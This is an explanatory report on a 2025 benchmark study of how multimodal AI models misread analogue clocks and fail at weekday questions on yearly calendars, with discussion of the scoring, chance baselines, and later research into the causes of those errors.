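# "Lost in Time": Saxena, Gema and Minervini's 2025 study of clock and calendar errors in multimodal AI models

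## What the study tested and how it scored the answers

In *Lost in Time* (2025), Saxena, Gema and Minervini tested seven AI models on pictures of analogue clocks and yearly calendars. The best clock reader, Google's Gemini 2.0, gave the exact time for 14 of the 62 clocks (22.58%). OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly, and every other model scored below 50%.

Rohit Saxena and Aryo Pradipta Gema were PhD students at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, where Pasquale Minervini was a lecturer in natural language processing. They posted the paper on 7 February 2025 on arXiv, where researchers share work before peer review. According to a University of Edinburgh notice from that March, *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, a peer-reviewed version was due to be presented in Singapore on 28 April. The presentation was planned for a workshop on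 reasoning and planning for large language models at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose programme lists the paper under a slightly different title, *Clock and Calendar Understanding Challenges in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The authors call the study preliminary and the dataset deliberately small.

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce text. A multimodal large language model (multimodal model for short) also accepts images and answers in text. Many of these models join an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to an existing language model. To read a clock, a multimodal model has to find where the hands point and convert those positions into hours, minutes and seconds. To answer a calendar question, it has to find the right cell in a grid and sometimes count days.

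### Why clocks and calendars

Saxena and colleagues chose clock and calendar tasks because they thought none of the big tests of multimodal models they listed specifically targeted them. Those tests include MMMU, which has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and MathVista, which covers mathematics in pictures.

The word "specifically" matters because one benchmark on the list already had a clock task. In *ReMI*, Kazemi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) showed models two clocks of different designs and asked for the difference between the times shown. The five models scored between 2.5% and 5%, even with ten minutes' leeway, while people got 80% on a sample of 20 problems. *Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) included both clock and calendar puzzles, with four answers to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 57% of the calendar puzzles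 right but only 25% of the clock puzzles, the score expected from guessing.

Those earlier tasks, however, mix reading with arithmetic. A model that gets the gap between two clocks wrong may have misread one of them, or it may have read both correctly and subtracted badly. Asking for the time on a single clock makes the cause of an error much clearer, which is probably the better argument for the new test.

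Some machines could already read clocks. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) built a neural network solely to tell the time, and it correctly read between 77% and 80% of the clocks in three collections of photographs and film images. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) rendered synthetic clocks with matching questions and answers to train multimodal models. But nobody had tested at length whether general-purpose models, as released, could read clocks and calendars.

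### The two datasets

ClockQA, the clock part of the test, has 62 images in six categories. Saxena and colleagues put the images and correct answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, so anyone can check the count.

| Category | Images | What the clock looks like | One of the true times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | Standard dial, one image for each whole hour | 7:00:00 |
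| Basic | 10 | Standard dial at assorted times | 10:40:15 |
| Black dial | 10 | Dark face | 2:24:38 |
| No second hand | 10 | Hour and minute hands only | 12:53:00 |
| Roman numerals | 10 | Roman numerals for the hours | 8:15:44 |
| Arrow hands | 10 | Arrows for hands | 6:49:58 |

The question is the same for every image. The model must read three hands, set to various times, on forty of the clocks. The rest are the easy clocks and those without a second hand.

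One clock in the "no second hand" category has 7:09:32 as its answer, which looks like a mistake. Someone reading that dial would say 7:09 or perhaps 7:10, and neither matches. If the scoring used that answer unchanged, the clock was almost impossible to answer correctly, but it is worth only 1.6 percentage points.

CalendarQA, the other half, uses ten images, each showing a full-year calendar for one of the years 2016 to 2025. Saxena and colleagues asked the same six questions about each image, making 60 in all. Every answer is a day of the week. Two questions are about famous dates, New Year's Day and Christmas. A third is about 15 March, the Ides of March, which the researchers class as less popular, and a fourth is about 21 November, which they picked at random.

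The last two are day-count questions, about the weekday of the 100th and 153rd days of the year, with 1 January defined in the prompt as day 1. In an ordinary year these days are 10 April and 2 June. In a leap year both fall one date earlier, and three of the ten calendars (2016, 2020 and 2024) are for leap years, so a model can't rely on one memorised date for each question.

### The models and the prompts

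Four of the seven models were closed, meaning their makers offer them as a service but don't release the models themselves: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 from Google DeepMind, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The other three were open models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, and ModelBest's MiniCPM-V-2.6. The "11B" and "7B" stand for roughly 11 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All seven models were current at the start of 2025 but are old now.

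Each prompt paired one image with one question. The clock question was "What time is shown on the clock in the given image?", followed by the instruction "Only output the time." The calendar prompts named a date, referred to the image, and ended with "Only output the day without explanation."

The researchers gave the models no worked examples, which is known as zero-shot testing. They ran the closed models on their default settings. For the open models, they fixed how the models pick words so that others could reproduce the answers. A program then extracted the time or weekday from each reply, dropping any explanation and expanding abbreviations, and compared it with the correct answer.

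The instruction to give only the answer makes scoring easy, but it may not treat all the models alike. Writing out the steps sometimes helps a language model, and this prompt rules that out. A reasoning model such as o1 is trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, and it can still do so without showing them. The other six models had little chance to do anything similar, so their scores in *Lost in Time* are for answers given with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, prompted most of their models to reason step by step.

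### How the scoring works

Saxena and colleagues scored the clock answers with four measures. In the formulas below, n is the number of clocks, T is the true time and P is the model's answer, both in seconds past twelve o'clock. Σ means the sum over all the clocks.

Exact match is the share of answers identical to the true time. The square bracket counts as 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't:

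Exact match = (1/n) × Σ [P = T]

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the true time. There are 43,200 seconds in twelve hours, and the formula always takes the shorter way round the dial:

Mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ min(|T − P|, 43,200 − |T − P|)

If a clock shows 12:05:00 and the model answers 11:55:00, plain subtraction, with 12:05:00 counted as 0:05:00, puts them 42,600 seconds apart, or nearly twelve hours. Measuring the shorter way around the dial gives the sensible figure of 600 seconds, or ten minutes. Measured this way, no answer can be off by more than 21,600 seconds (six hours).

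The other two measures treat the hour and the minute separately, with the same wraparound. H and M are the true hour and minute, and h and m are the model's:

Hour error = (1/n) × Σ min(|H − h|, 12 − |H − h|)

Minute error = (1/n) × Σ min(|M − m|, 60 − |M − m|)

There is no separate measure for seconds. The hour error can also overstate a mistake. If a clock shows 7:00:00, an answer of 6:59:00 is one minute off, but its hour error is one hour because the measure compares only the 6 and the 7.

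Exact match is a severe test because it scores a near miss the same as an answer six hours out. For example, Gemini read a clock showing 10:40:15 as 10:39:15. The answer was off by one minute, or six degrees of the minute hand's travel, but exact match counts it as a failure. The other measures show how close it was: an absolute error of 60 seconds, an hour error of zero and a minute error of one.

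Other researchers have scored answers more leniently. Yang and colleagues accepted a minute reading within one minute either way, which they thought was "close to the limit of human readability", especially on clocks without a second hand. Gemini's 10:39:15 is correct by that rule. It would also fall well inside the ten minutes Kazemi and colleagues allowed, although their tolerance applied to the difference between two clocks. ClockQA's exact-match scores therefore can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures in either paper.

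The prompt never asks for seconds, which makes exact match even stricter. Most people would read a clock showing 10:40:15 as "10:40". Only 23 of the 62 true times in the published list end in zero seconds, so a model that read every clock perfectly but gave only hours and minutes would score 37% on exact match, with an average error of less than a minute. It is hard to tell how much this lowered the real models' scores, but it was probably not much, because in the sample answers printed with the paper, nearly all the models gave seconds when the clock had a second hand.

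Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness: a few very wrong answers can raise it sharply. One answer that is six hours out adds as much to the average as 360 answers that are each a minute out. A high figure could therefore come from a model that is usually right but occasionally far off, or from one that is always somewhat wrong. The two measures are much more useful together than either is alone.

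Scoring the calendars is simpler. Accuracy is the share of weekdays the model got right. "Lost in Time" also reports precision, recall and F1, three standard measures for sorting answers into categories. For Tuesday, for example, precision is the share of the model's "Tuesday" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true Tuesdays that the model found. F1 combines the two. Accuracy is the most useful figure for comparing models, and recall adds no information because it equals accuracy for every model in the published results.

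### What guessing would score

An error of 10,000 seconds is hard to interpret unless you know how large the error would be from guessing. The paper doesn't give a chance level, so the chance figures here were calculated for this report.

A random guess at the time on a 12-hour dial would be off by three hours (10,800 seconds) on average, because the error is equally likely to be anything from zero to 21,600 seconds. The average hour error would also be 3, since the twelve possible guesses are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 hours from the true hour, for a total of 36. The same sum over the sixty possible minutes is 900, which gives an average minute error of 15. The chance of matching the true time to the second would be one in 43,200.

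On the calendar questions, a random guess at the weekday is right one time in seven, or 14.3%. That averages between eight and nine correct answers out of 60, though luck could easily move the score a few questions either way.

A model could also give the same answer every time instead of guessing at random. The score for this strategy has to be calculated separately, using the true answers. Answering 12:00:00 to all 62 clocks would produce a mean absolute error of about 11,100 seconds and one exact match, on the easy clock that shows twelve. Answering 10:10:00 throughout would give about 11,300 seconds and no matches. Both average errors are slightly worse than random guessing. On the calendars, a fixed answer can do a little better than chance. Monday is correct for 11 of the 60 questions, so a model that always said Monday would score 18.3%.

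## How the models misread clocks

Telling the time from a dial takes four steps. The reader has to find the hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge the angle of each, and convert the two angles into a time. The conversion is simple arithmetic. At h hours and m minutes, counting twelve o'clock as h = 0 and measuring clockwise from the 12, the hands stand at:

Hour hand = 30h + m/2 degrees

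Minute hand = 6m degrees

At 7:45, for example, the hour hand is at 232.5°, three quarters of the way from the 7 to the 8, and the minute hand is at 270°, on the 9. Dividing the minute hand's angle by 6 gives the minutes, and dividing the hour hand's angle by 30 and dropping the fraction gives the hour.

Saxena and colleagues asked the models only for the final time, so the scores don't show which step failed. The wrong answers contain some clues, and later experiments tested the steps separately.

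### Which models beat guessing

The last two rows of this table are yardsticks: one for random guessing, and one for a model that answers 10:10 to every clock.

| Model | Exact match | Mean absolute error (seconds) | Hour error | Minute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22.58% | 6,494 | 1.82 | 6.40 |
| GPT-4o | 8.06% | 8,268 | 2.29 | 11.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.45% | 7,964 | 2.13 | 12.32 |
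| o1 | 4.84% | 7,954 | 2.21 | 8.19 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.23% | 10,826 | 3.02 | 13.08 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 3.23% | 11,079 | 3.06 | 10.73 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 11,168 | 3.06 | 13.16 |
| *Random guessing* | *about 0%* | *10,800* | *3.00* | *15.00* |
| *Always 10:10* | *0%* | *about 11,300* | *3.10* | *13.19* |

The hour errors of the three open models, Llama 3.2, MiniCPM and Qwen2-VL, match those of random guessing. Their minute errors are slightly better than chance, but this is weak evidence that they can read the minute hand. More than half of the 62 clocks have the minute hand between the 12 and the 4, so a model that always answered 10:10 would also average less than the 15-minute error expected from random guessing. Qwen2-VL's scores are almost exactly what always answering 10:10 would produce. MiniCPM's minute error is lower, so it may have used some information from the minute hand.

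The four closed models did better than guessing. Random guesses on 62 clocks would produce an average error below 9,200 seconds (about 2 hours 33 minutes) only about one time in fifty, and all four models were well below that. Even so, Gemini's average error was 1 hour 48 minutes.

The ranking of the models below Gemini depends on the measure. GPT-4o had five exact matches to o1's three, but o1 had a smaller average error and was much closer on the minutes.

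### Whole hours and clock styles

Together, the seven models got 30 exact matches in 434 attempts. Based on an appendix to the paper that lists which models misread each whole hour, 23 of the 30 were on whole hours, the easiest clocks to read.

For 9:00, the appendix gives the number of wrong models as four but lists five. Only o1 could have been right on that time without exceeding its overall total, so the count is either 23 or 24.

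If the five names are right, Gemini read nine of the 12 whole hours correctly but only five of the other 50 clocks. GPT-4o and o1 each read one of those 50 correctly, and the other four models read none. Together, the seven models had seven exact matches in 350 attempts, or 2%, compared with 27% on whole hours. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which also requires the right number of seconds on 39 of the 50 harder clocks.

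The models gave too few correct answers to say much about clock styles. Saxena and colleagues report that Roman numerals and arrow hands increased the errors, and that removing the second hand didn't help. The second-hand result is more informative because those clocks should have been easier to read, with one fewer hand to confuse and, in all but one case, no seconds to get right.

The effect of Roman numerals is less certain. In *It's Time to Get It Right* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test, on photographs, of a model they had trained to read clocks. It scored 46.8% on dials with Roman numerals and 48.2% on dials with ordinary numerals, but only 36.2% on dials with no numerals.

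### Default answers

All seven models misread the clocks showing 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, but six of them got 12:00 right. Those correct answers may not show that the models can read a clock. Of the six sample clocks in the paper, Llama 3.2 answered 12:00 for three, none of which showed 12:00. A model that answered 12:00 half the time, whatever the picture, would have an even chance of being right when the clock did show 12:00.

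The same pattern appears in the answers for the sample clock set to 7:00. Gemini read it correctly, but Llama 3.2 and MiniCPM answered 12:00, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL answered within a few seconds of 10:10. Answers near 10:10 are more common than answers of 12:00. Of the 42 sample answers, 15 fall between 10:08 and 10:11, although none of the six clocks shows a time near that range.

The likely source is advertising, where watches and clocks almost always show 10:10. Image generators also tend to draw clocks at this time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of clocks without specifying a time, and 72% of the dials showed 10:10. Cazzaniga presumes that the generators learned this from their training photographs, but the experiment didn't test that.

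Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, counted how often newer multimodal models read clocks as 10:10. Their benchmark, MeasureBench, covers clocks, pressure gauges, rulers and other measuring instruments. They avoided photographs of clocks at 10:10, so almost every such answer was wrong. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% of the clock photographs and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 20%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick hardly ever did.

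Lin and colleagues then tried to train away the habit of answering 10:10. They rewarded a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for correct readings on 3,900 synthetic images of instruments, with the clock times spread evenly round the dial. Its share of 10:10 answers on clock photographs fell from 23.7% to 3.4%. This is good evidence that uneven training data causes the habit, or at least keeps it going.

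Models that don't favor 10:10 can still read instruments poorly. The retrained model's accuracy on real photographs of all instruments rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%, with the biggest gains on simpler instruments such as single-needle dials. Another Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, never answered 10:10 when shown a clock photograph, but it read only 8.2% of the real dials correctly.

### Hand swaps

On the 7:00 clock, o1 answered 12:35, which is the time you get if you swap the hour and minute hands. The hour hand was at 210°, which is 35 minutes on the minute scale (210 ÷ 6), and the minute hand was at 0°, which is 12 on the hour scale.

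The swapped reading doesn't match the image, though. At 12:35 the hour hand would be at 17.5°, more than halfway from the 12 to the 1, but on this clock both hands point exactly at a numeral. Someone who checked the two hands against each other could rule out 12:35 even if the hands were the same length.

On the sample clock showing 12:53, five models answered 10:09 or 10:10. They may have given the default answer again or confused the hands, since swapping them gives a similar time, 10:04. Telling these causes apart requires testing models on many clocks.

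Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, ran such a test on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released after those in "Lost in Time". They drew synthetic clocks in three versions: normal, with a distorted dial, and with thinner hands ending in arrowheads. They measured the model's average error on 150 random times for each version. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on this one task with 300 more images of each version, and measured the error again.

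| Clock version | Error before fine-tuning (seconds) | Error after fine-tuning (seconds) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 232 | 34 | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 | 784 | 43% |
| Thin arrow hands | 3,727 | 2,894 | 22% |

The new hands caused far more error than the distorted dial, which a person might expect to be the hardest to read. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 confused the hands on 45 of the arrow-hand clocks and told them apart on 99. They couldn't classify the other six answers. The average error was 10,089 seconds when the model confused the hands and 882 seconds when it didn't, so those 45 clocks account for about 84% of the total error. They found no swapped hands in the answers for the normal clocks.

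They suspect that GPT-4.1 had come to rely on the thickness of the hands to tell them apart. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the thickness and the tips together, so it can't show which mattered. The result may still explain why the arrow hands in ClockQA, which Saxena and colleagues had included as a more obvious pointer, didn't help.

Swapping the hour and minute hands is sometimes an understandable mistake. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example from a cognitive screening test in which patients draw a clock. The model read a drawing of 12:20 as 4:00, but the two hands were similar in length, and a person might have hesitated too.

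Choi and colleagues tried to correct the confusion through training. They collected 12,483 pictures of clocks, mostly photographs of real scenes, into a dataset called TickTockVQA, and kept 5,247 for testing. An answer counted as correct if the hour was right and the minute was off by no more than two. They told the models in the prompt that the hour hand is the short, thick one, but Llama 3.2, one of the models tested in "Lost in Time", scored only 1.41% before this training.

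The first stage of training was ordinary fine-tuning on the other 7,236 images. For the second, Choi and colleagues used a method they call Swap-DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. The answer to prefer was always the true time. The answer to avoid was the fine-tuned model's own misreading or, if it had read the clock correctly, the time a hand swap would give, such as 6:18 for a clock showing 3:30.

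| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After Swap-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 1.41% | 45.78% | 46.22% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.12% | 34.21% | 35.32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.04% | 20.34% | 23.06% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the training images, and Swap-DPO added 0.5 to 3 points. The best model still misread more than half of the test clocks, while Choi and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%.

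Swap-DPO had little to correct, because clean swaps were rare in this test. When Choi and colleagues also accepted swapped readings as correct, the untrained Llama 3.2's accuracy rose only from 1.41% to 2.02%. The fully trained version's accuracy rose from 46.22% to 48.48%, so swaps made up about 4% of its remaining errors.

The two tests differ, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 84% from the arrow-hand clocks. Swapping the hands produces a recognisable wrong time only if the model has judged both angles well. GPT-4.1 could do that on clean synthetic dials, so swaps stood out among its errors. On photographs with glare, clutter and odd viewing angles, models often fail at an earlier step than telling the hands apart.

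### Angles and the final conversion

Fu and colleagues also tested angle reading by itself. They showed GPT-4.1 a dial with only an hour hand and asked which of the 60 minute marks it pointed to. The marks are 6° apart, and the average error was 6.5° with the normal hand and 8.1° with the thin arrow hand. So the new shape made a single hand only slightly harder to read.

The model located the normal hour hand less accurately when it appeared alone than on a complete clock, where its answers placed the hand within 2.4° on average. The model may be better at recognising familiar arrangements of hands than at measuring an angle, but the results may also differ because it was asked a different question in each case.

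The length of the hand may matter more than its shape. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* (Fuego, 2026) reports informal tests in which two 2026 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, read a pointer drawn on a half-circle marked with letters. When the tip reached the letters, Opus was right in all 185 trials. When the pointer was three quarters as long, Opus was right in 51% of trials, and some of its answers were almost at the opposite end of the scale. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 94% to 47%.

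The older models show a similar weakness with the short hour hand. On the ClockQA sample showing 2:24:38, Gemini answered 10:25:39 and o1 answered 9:25:40. Both were within two of the correct minutes and seconds, but their answers were several hours off.

Lengthening the hour hand on a two-handed clock didn't solve the problem, because the hands then looked alike and the models swapped them. Sonnet and Opus each got 29 of 50 readings right. Fuego next coloured the hour hand red and the minute hand blue and explained the colours in the prompt. The models almost stopped swapping the hands, and Sonnet's score rose to 43 and Opus's to 38.

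In the remaining errors, the models tended to take the nearest numeral for the hour instead of the last one the hand had passed, reading 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40. Reminding them of the rule fixed some of these errors but made both models read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Overall, Sonnet got slightly worse and Opus slightly better. The tests separate the steps well, but they used only ten clock settings, so the percentages are rough.

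### Too few varied images, or weak spatial perception?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training images that show too few different times and styles. The default answers fit this explanation, as does Llama 3.2's improvement from 1.41% to 45.78% after fine-tuning on about 7,000 images.

The variety of training clocks seems to matter more than their number. When Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on plain synthetic clocks instead, it reached only 22.09% on the same test. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, increasing the number of synthetic clocks from 12,000 to 100,000 raised accuracy from about 7% to 18%, but using a million added less than one more percentage point.

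Not knowing the method is a poor explanation for these errors, since a model can describe the procedure perfectly and still misjudge where a pointer is. When Lin and colleagues gave models step-by-step instructions for reading each instrument, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for GPT-5. Extra reasoning before the answer barely helped either.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *State Beyond Appearance*, looked for the weakness in the numbers that the models' image encoders produce. They found that these numbers often differed widely between pictures of the same time, and that 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. An encoder that captured the time well would produce similar numbers for the same time, whatever the lighting or camera angle, and distinct numbers for different times. Accuracy also fell sharply when the camera tilted or the light changed, even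 though the time stayed the same.

That is direct evidence of weak spatial perception, but the training images could still be the cause, because an encoder learns what to represent from them. Yang and colleagues' clock-reading network learned largely from synthetic images, helped by a component that first straightens the dial. So useful images aren't hard to make, but a general-purpose model seems to learn less from them.

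Both explanations are probably partly right. Lopsided training images explain the default answers and much of the low accuracy well, but weak spatial perception better explains why so many errors remain after training on thousands of clocks.

Training can reduce this weakness. Hu and colleagues trained an encoder to group clock pictures by the time they show, which raised the share of pictures whose closest match showed the same time from 77% to 90%. General-purpose models have also improved enough that Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as automatic clock readers, though they checked the readings against a purpose-built reader and human annotators.

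## How the models answered calendar questions

A yearly calendar offers two ways to find a weekday. You can look the date up: find the November block, find the 21 in it and read the heading of that column. Or you can count forward from 1 January. Weekdays repeat every seven days, so only the remainder after dividing by seven matters:

Weekday of day n = weekday of 1 January + remainder of (n − 1) ÷ 7

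The year 2025 began on a Wednesday. Its 100th day comes 99 days, or 14 weeks and 1 day, after 1 January, so it falls on a Thursday. The 153rd day comes 152 days, or 21 weeks and 5 days, after 1 January, so it falls on a Monday.

These remainders are the same every year, including leap years, so the 100th day always falls one weekday after 1 January and the 153rd falls five weekdays after. To answer a day-count question, a model therefore only needs to read the weekday of 1 January from the calendar. It could instead convert the 100th day to 10 April and look up that date, but then it would have to allow for leap years.

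### Scores by question

The table shows how many times each model answered each question correctly across the ten calendars for 2016 to 2025. The counts are calculated from percentages that Saxena and colleagues published.

| Model | Overall accuracy | New Year's Day | Christmas | 15 March | 21 November | 100th day | 153rd day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
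| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.67% | 7 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.33% | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 31.67% | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.33% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.67% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Random guessing* | *14.3%* | *1.4* | *1.4* | *1.4* | *1.4* | *1.4* | *1.4* |

The three open models with the lowest scores did no better than guessing. MiniCPM did best of the three, with 12 of 60 answers right, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in seven. Llama 3.2 scored below chance, partly because it didn't always answer the question. When the researchers asked which day of the week Christmas was in 2020, it answered "December 25".

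All four closed models beat guessing overall, but only o1 clearly did so on the day-count questions. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini together got 63 of 120 answers right on the four named dates and 10 of 60 on the day counts, where guessing would get between eight and nine.

In the sample answers for 2025, GPT-4o and Claude both correctly put New Year's Day on a Wednesday but got the 100th day wrong. It falls only one weekday later, on a Thursday, but GPT-4o answered Tuesday and Claude answered Monday. MiniCPM got the 100th day right, but probably by luck, because it had put New Year's Day on a Monday, which would make the 100th day a Tuesday.

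Some public accounts of these scores are misleading. The University of Edinburgh notice said the best model got date calculations wrong one-fifth of the time. That is o1's error rate across all six questions, but on the two day-count questions it was wrong 30% of the time. Live Science's *AI models can't tell time or read a calendar, study reveals* reported 26.3% accuracy on calendars, but the seven models in the paper average 36%.

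### Memorised holidays

Saxena and colleagues report that accuracy fell on lesser-known dates and on questions that need arithmetic. They suggest that closed models such as o1 and Claude did better than the open ones on popular holidays because the closed models had memorised patterns from their training data.

The models clearly did worse on day counts, but it isn't clear that they did worse on lesser-known dates. Together, the seven models got 61 of 140 answers right on New Year's Day and Christmas, and 55 of 140 on 15 March and 21 November. GPT-4o accounts for the whole difference. The other six models got 46 of 120 right on the holidays and 48 of 120 on the other two dates.

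Claude answered correctly about Christmas on three of ten calendars and about 15 March on eight of ten. This doesn't fit well with the idea that it relied on memorised holidays, though with so few questions, luck could explain part of the gap.

GPT-4o fits the suggestion much better, with nine correct answers on New Year's Day and two on 21 November. But its good score on New Year's Day may not come from memory, because that date is also the easiest to find, in the first row of the first month.

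### Did the models need the picture?

Memory could have helped with ordinary dates too. In *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, Han and Liu (2026) asked open models for the weekdays of 100 dates in text alone, without letting them reason first. Models with 4 billion parameters or more got between 34% and 84% right, and most of their wrong answers were one day off. Han and Liu think this pattern and the very short replies suggest that the models were recalling weekdays learned from text.

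Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a similar view from a much larger text-only test in ten languages. They also prevented the models from reasoning step by step. Accuracy on weekdays and on the first and last days of a week dropped sharply for years after 2050, while accuracy on adding days to a date held steady through 2095. A model that calculated weekdays by a rule should do as well for 2080 as for 2025, but there is little text about 2080. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also scored 98% on these weekday and week questions in Hindi and 38% in English, although the calendar is the same in both.

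Training text probably covers all ten years in CalendarQA well. The prompt doesn't name the year, so a model would have to read it from the picture. It could then answer from memory without finding the date in the grid.

The paper describes no text-only control, which would have shown how often the models answered without using the calendar picture. The simplest version would remove the picture and put the year in the question, as in "Which day of the week is 21 November 2020?" If a model scored just as well that way, its CalendarQA score would be poor evidence that it can read a calendar. If it scored much worse, it must have been using the picture.

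For the day counts, the control could include the weekday of 1 January in words. If a model still failed, its problem would be counting rather than reading. Another useful check would be to shift every weekday heading on the calendar by one day and see whether a model gives the shifted weekday, read from the grid, or the real one, from memory.

The closest thing to a text-only control is the English part of the test by Mazzia and colleagues, which included two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored 92.5% and 77.5% on a mix of weekday and week questions without pictures. In CalendarQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on the four named dates. The pictures may therefore have hurt more than they helped, but the questions differ too much to be sure, and the text-only questions stated the full date.

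### A possible missed leap day

One of the paper's sample calendars is for 2020, although its caption says 2019. Both 2020 and 2025 began on a Wednesday, but 2020 was a leap year, so every date after 29 February fell one weekday later than in 2025.

| Date | Weekday in 2025 | Weekday in 2020 | GPT-4o's answer for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November | Friday | Saturday | Friday |
| Christmas | Thursday | Friday | Thursday |

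Both of GPT-4o's answers would be right in a non-leap year that began on a Wednesday. The model seems to have counted from the correct starting day but left out 29 February.

Two answers aren't enough to show that GPT-4o missed the leap day, however. Reading one column too far to the left would produce the same two errors. Faulty recall could also produce them, since most of the wrong weekdays in Han and Liu's test were one day off. GPT-4o's answers for 2016 and 2024, the other two leap years, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper prints only a handful of individual answers.

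Leap years can't explain most of GPT-4o's mistakes. It got 21 November wrong on eight of the ten calendars, and at most three of those eight were for leap years.

### Why o1 did better

The models had to reply with only the weekday. As a reasoning model, o1 could work through the count first, while the others had to answer more or less immediately.

o1's lead was widest on the questions that took the most working out, as we would expect if better reasoning explains the lead. On the named dates, o1 scored 85% and the other three closed models averaged 53%. On the day counts, o1 scored 70% and the others averaged 17%. Better visual perception is a less likely explanation because o1 read clocks badly, although finding a printed number is a different skill from judging an angle.

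Live Science quotes Saxena as saying that arithmetic is "trivial for traditional computers but not for large language models", because these models predict answers from patterns in their training data. This explanation fits the models that answered immediately quite well, but it fits o1 less well, since o1 got 14 of the 20 day counts right.

Still, o1 differed from the other models in more than its ability to reason before answering. A fair test would run the same model with and without reasoning, as Han and Liu did in text with a harder counting problem. The traditional Chinese calendar names days in a repeating cycle of 60. To work out a day's name, a model has to count the days from a date with a known name, divide by 60 and take the remainder. The calculation is the same as for weekdays, but with 60 in place of 7 and often a count of thousands of days.

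Without reasoning, none of the eleven open models got more than 4% of the day names right. With reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B rose from 4% to 86%, and its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rose from 4% to 61%. When Han and Liu raised the limit on how much the models could write, the scores reached 92% and 87%. This is strong evidence that reasoning before answering can greatly improve how well models count days, and it makes it much more believable that reasoning also explains o1's performance.

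Reasoning didn't help every model. Older Qwen models still scored 2% or less, and their written reasoning rarely started from a date with the correct weekday. CalendarQA is easier in this respect because the starting point, the weekday of 1 January, is printed on the calendar.

### Date arithmetic in newer models

The best recent models can do this kind of counting in text. Han and Liu also tested three Anthropic models from 2026, all with reasoning, on the sixty-day cycle. Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% of the day names right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 96% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 got 71%. The two larger models should have little trouble dividing 152 by 7.

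Small models that answer directly can make mistakes even in the last step of working out a weekday, counting forward from a known day. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test with 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", with gaps of one to seven days. A Llama model got 86% right, a Qwen model 77% and a Mistral model 59%.

Other date problems have more awkward rules. When clocks go forward, for example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests clock changes, time zones and week numbers, again in text. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano scored between 73% and 77% without worked examples. On a set of 500 realistically worded questions, the open models that produced usable answers scored between 10% and 28%. The test didn't include the largest models, so it is weak evidence of how well the best AI can do.

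In practice, a model can use a tool instead of doing the calculation itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) classes finding the weekday of an arbitrary date as hard to do unaided, and supplies a tool that returns the answer. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o, to convert dates between the ordinary calendar and five others, such as the Hebrew and Islamic calendars. The models averaged 34.5% unaided, while a system that let a language model write code and call a date converter averaged 95.31%.

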